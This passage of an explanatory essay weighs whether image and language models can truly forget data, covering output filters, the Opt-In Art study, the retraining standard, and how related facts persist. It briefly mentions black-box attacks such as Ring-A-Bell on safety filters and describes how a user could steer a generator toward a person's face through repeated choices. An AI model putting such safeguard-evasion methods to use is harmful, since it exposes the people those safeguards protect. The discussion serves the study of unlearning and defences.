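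Blocking pictures of a person can conflict with removing knowledge of them. An output check has to recognise the person to block the pictures, so the service as a whole must keep information that its operator has promised to remove.

Someone who only wants to stop fake pictures may not need to remove knowledge from the model. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, since making it hard to reach can be enough. They prefer removal because developers tend to overestimate how well their safeguards resist attack. That concern matters most for models people can download. Users of an online service can't retrain the model, so how quickly it could relearn a face doesn't matter there, and a hardened text encoder can stop nearly all black-box searches like Ring-A-Bell.

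### An image model that had never seen art

A study of painting styles gives some idea of how much a developer would achieve by training an image generator without any photographs of a particular person.

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained an image generator almost entirely without art. They started with a large collection of photographs and discarded those whose captions or content suggested paintings, drawings or similar work, which left 9.1 million. They trained the denoiser and the image encoder from scratch, and replaced CLIP with a text encoder trained only on text. They estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data included more than 191 million images containing art.

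The researchers then chose 17 artists and trained a small LoRA adapter for each on 9 to 50 paintings, averaging about 22. Participants saw three real works by an artist and two generated pictures, one from the adapted model and one from Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name. They picked the adapted model's picture as the better match for the artist's style 76% of the time.

That comparison favours the adapted model, which had just trained on the paintings. In a fairer comparison, Stable Diffusion has an adapter too, and the two models then did about equally well at restyling existing pictures. So a model that had seen almost no art learned a style from 22 paintings about as well as one that had seen millions of examples.

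Earlier exposure to art still helped with copying styles. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture without any training, scored 0.47 for style on Stable Diffusion but 0.22 on the art-free model. People also preferred StyleAligned's results on Stable Diffusion to those of the adapted art-free model more than two-thirds of the time. A model seems to need some training to imitate an unfamiliar kind of picture, though it can copy a familiar kind from an example.

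The researchers inspected 10,000 of the remaining images and found that the filter had missed art in about 0.7% of them, mostly things like sculptures and logos that happened to be in a photograph. They found no paintings, but with a sample of that size, the whole set could still contain as many as 2,700. It seems unlikely that so few would explain success with 17 different artists.

Leaving one person out of the training data is a far smaller change than leaving out nearly all art. The generator would still learn how faces vary and how they look from different angles from a huge number of pictures of other people. It would lack only what distinguishes this person's face, which a reference photograph or a small adapter supplies. Ren and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about artists, warning that restrictions on training data may not be enough to protect their styles.

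This limits how much protection the retraining standard can provide. The standard requires relearning to take as much work as it would for a model that never had the data. That can be a lot of work for multiplication or medicine, but a person's face may take only 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer. A model could therefore meet the standard perfectly and still give that person almost no protection against anyone willing to train it.

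### Which knowledge is hard to rebuild

Leaving the photographs out does remove the link between the name and the face, which a model can't recover from general knowledge. Nothing about the words "Albert Einstein" implies white hair and a moustache, just as a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If the training data never connected the name to the face, a user who types only the name will get a picture of someone else.

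Descriptions supply only a little of the missing information. Ten yes-or-no features that each halved the number of candidates would still leave about 8 million of the world's 8 billion people. A user with a photograph to compare against could narrow this further by repeatedly choosing the closest picture and asking for changes, much as a witness works with a police artist. In principle, 33 choices that each halved the number of candidates would single out one person. Real features don't divide people so evenly and generators don't follow instructions so precisely, but even a user who can only type might still be able to produce the face.

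Facts are hardest to reconstruct when they are arbitrary, precise and rare in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for detailed scientific knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents. Filtering seems to work less well for general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on particular facts. The protein models support the claim about detailed knowledge, since they became good at modelling a family of viruses only with data from that family and didn't readily generalise from others.

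Facts that follow from other facts are harder to remove. A model that has lost the name of someone's grandmother can recover it if it still stores the names of the person's father and the father's mother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four methods on 55 target facts, in a setting that included family relationships. None could remove both the target facts and most of their supporting facts while keeping 80% accuracy on the rest. Bogen and colleagues describe a looser version of the problem, in which a model infers someone's health from their address and age using what it has learned about similar people.

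Models can also learn a skill from the small amount of relevant data that filtering misses. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents, although its developers had trained it on English text. Filtering out faces is easier, because a few dozen missed pictures of a person would still be well below the imitation threshold.
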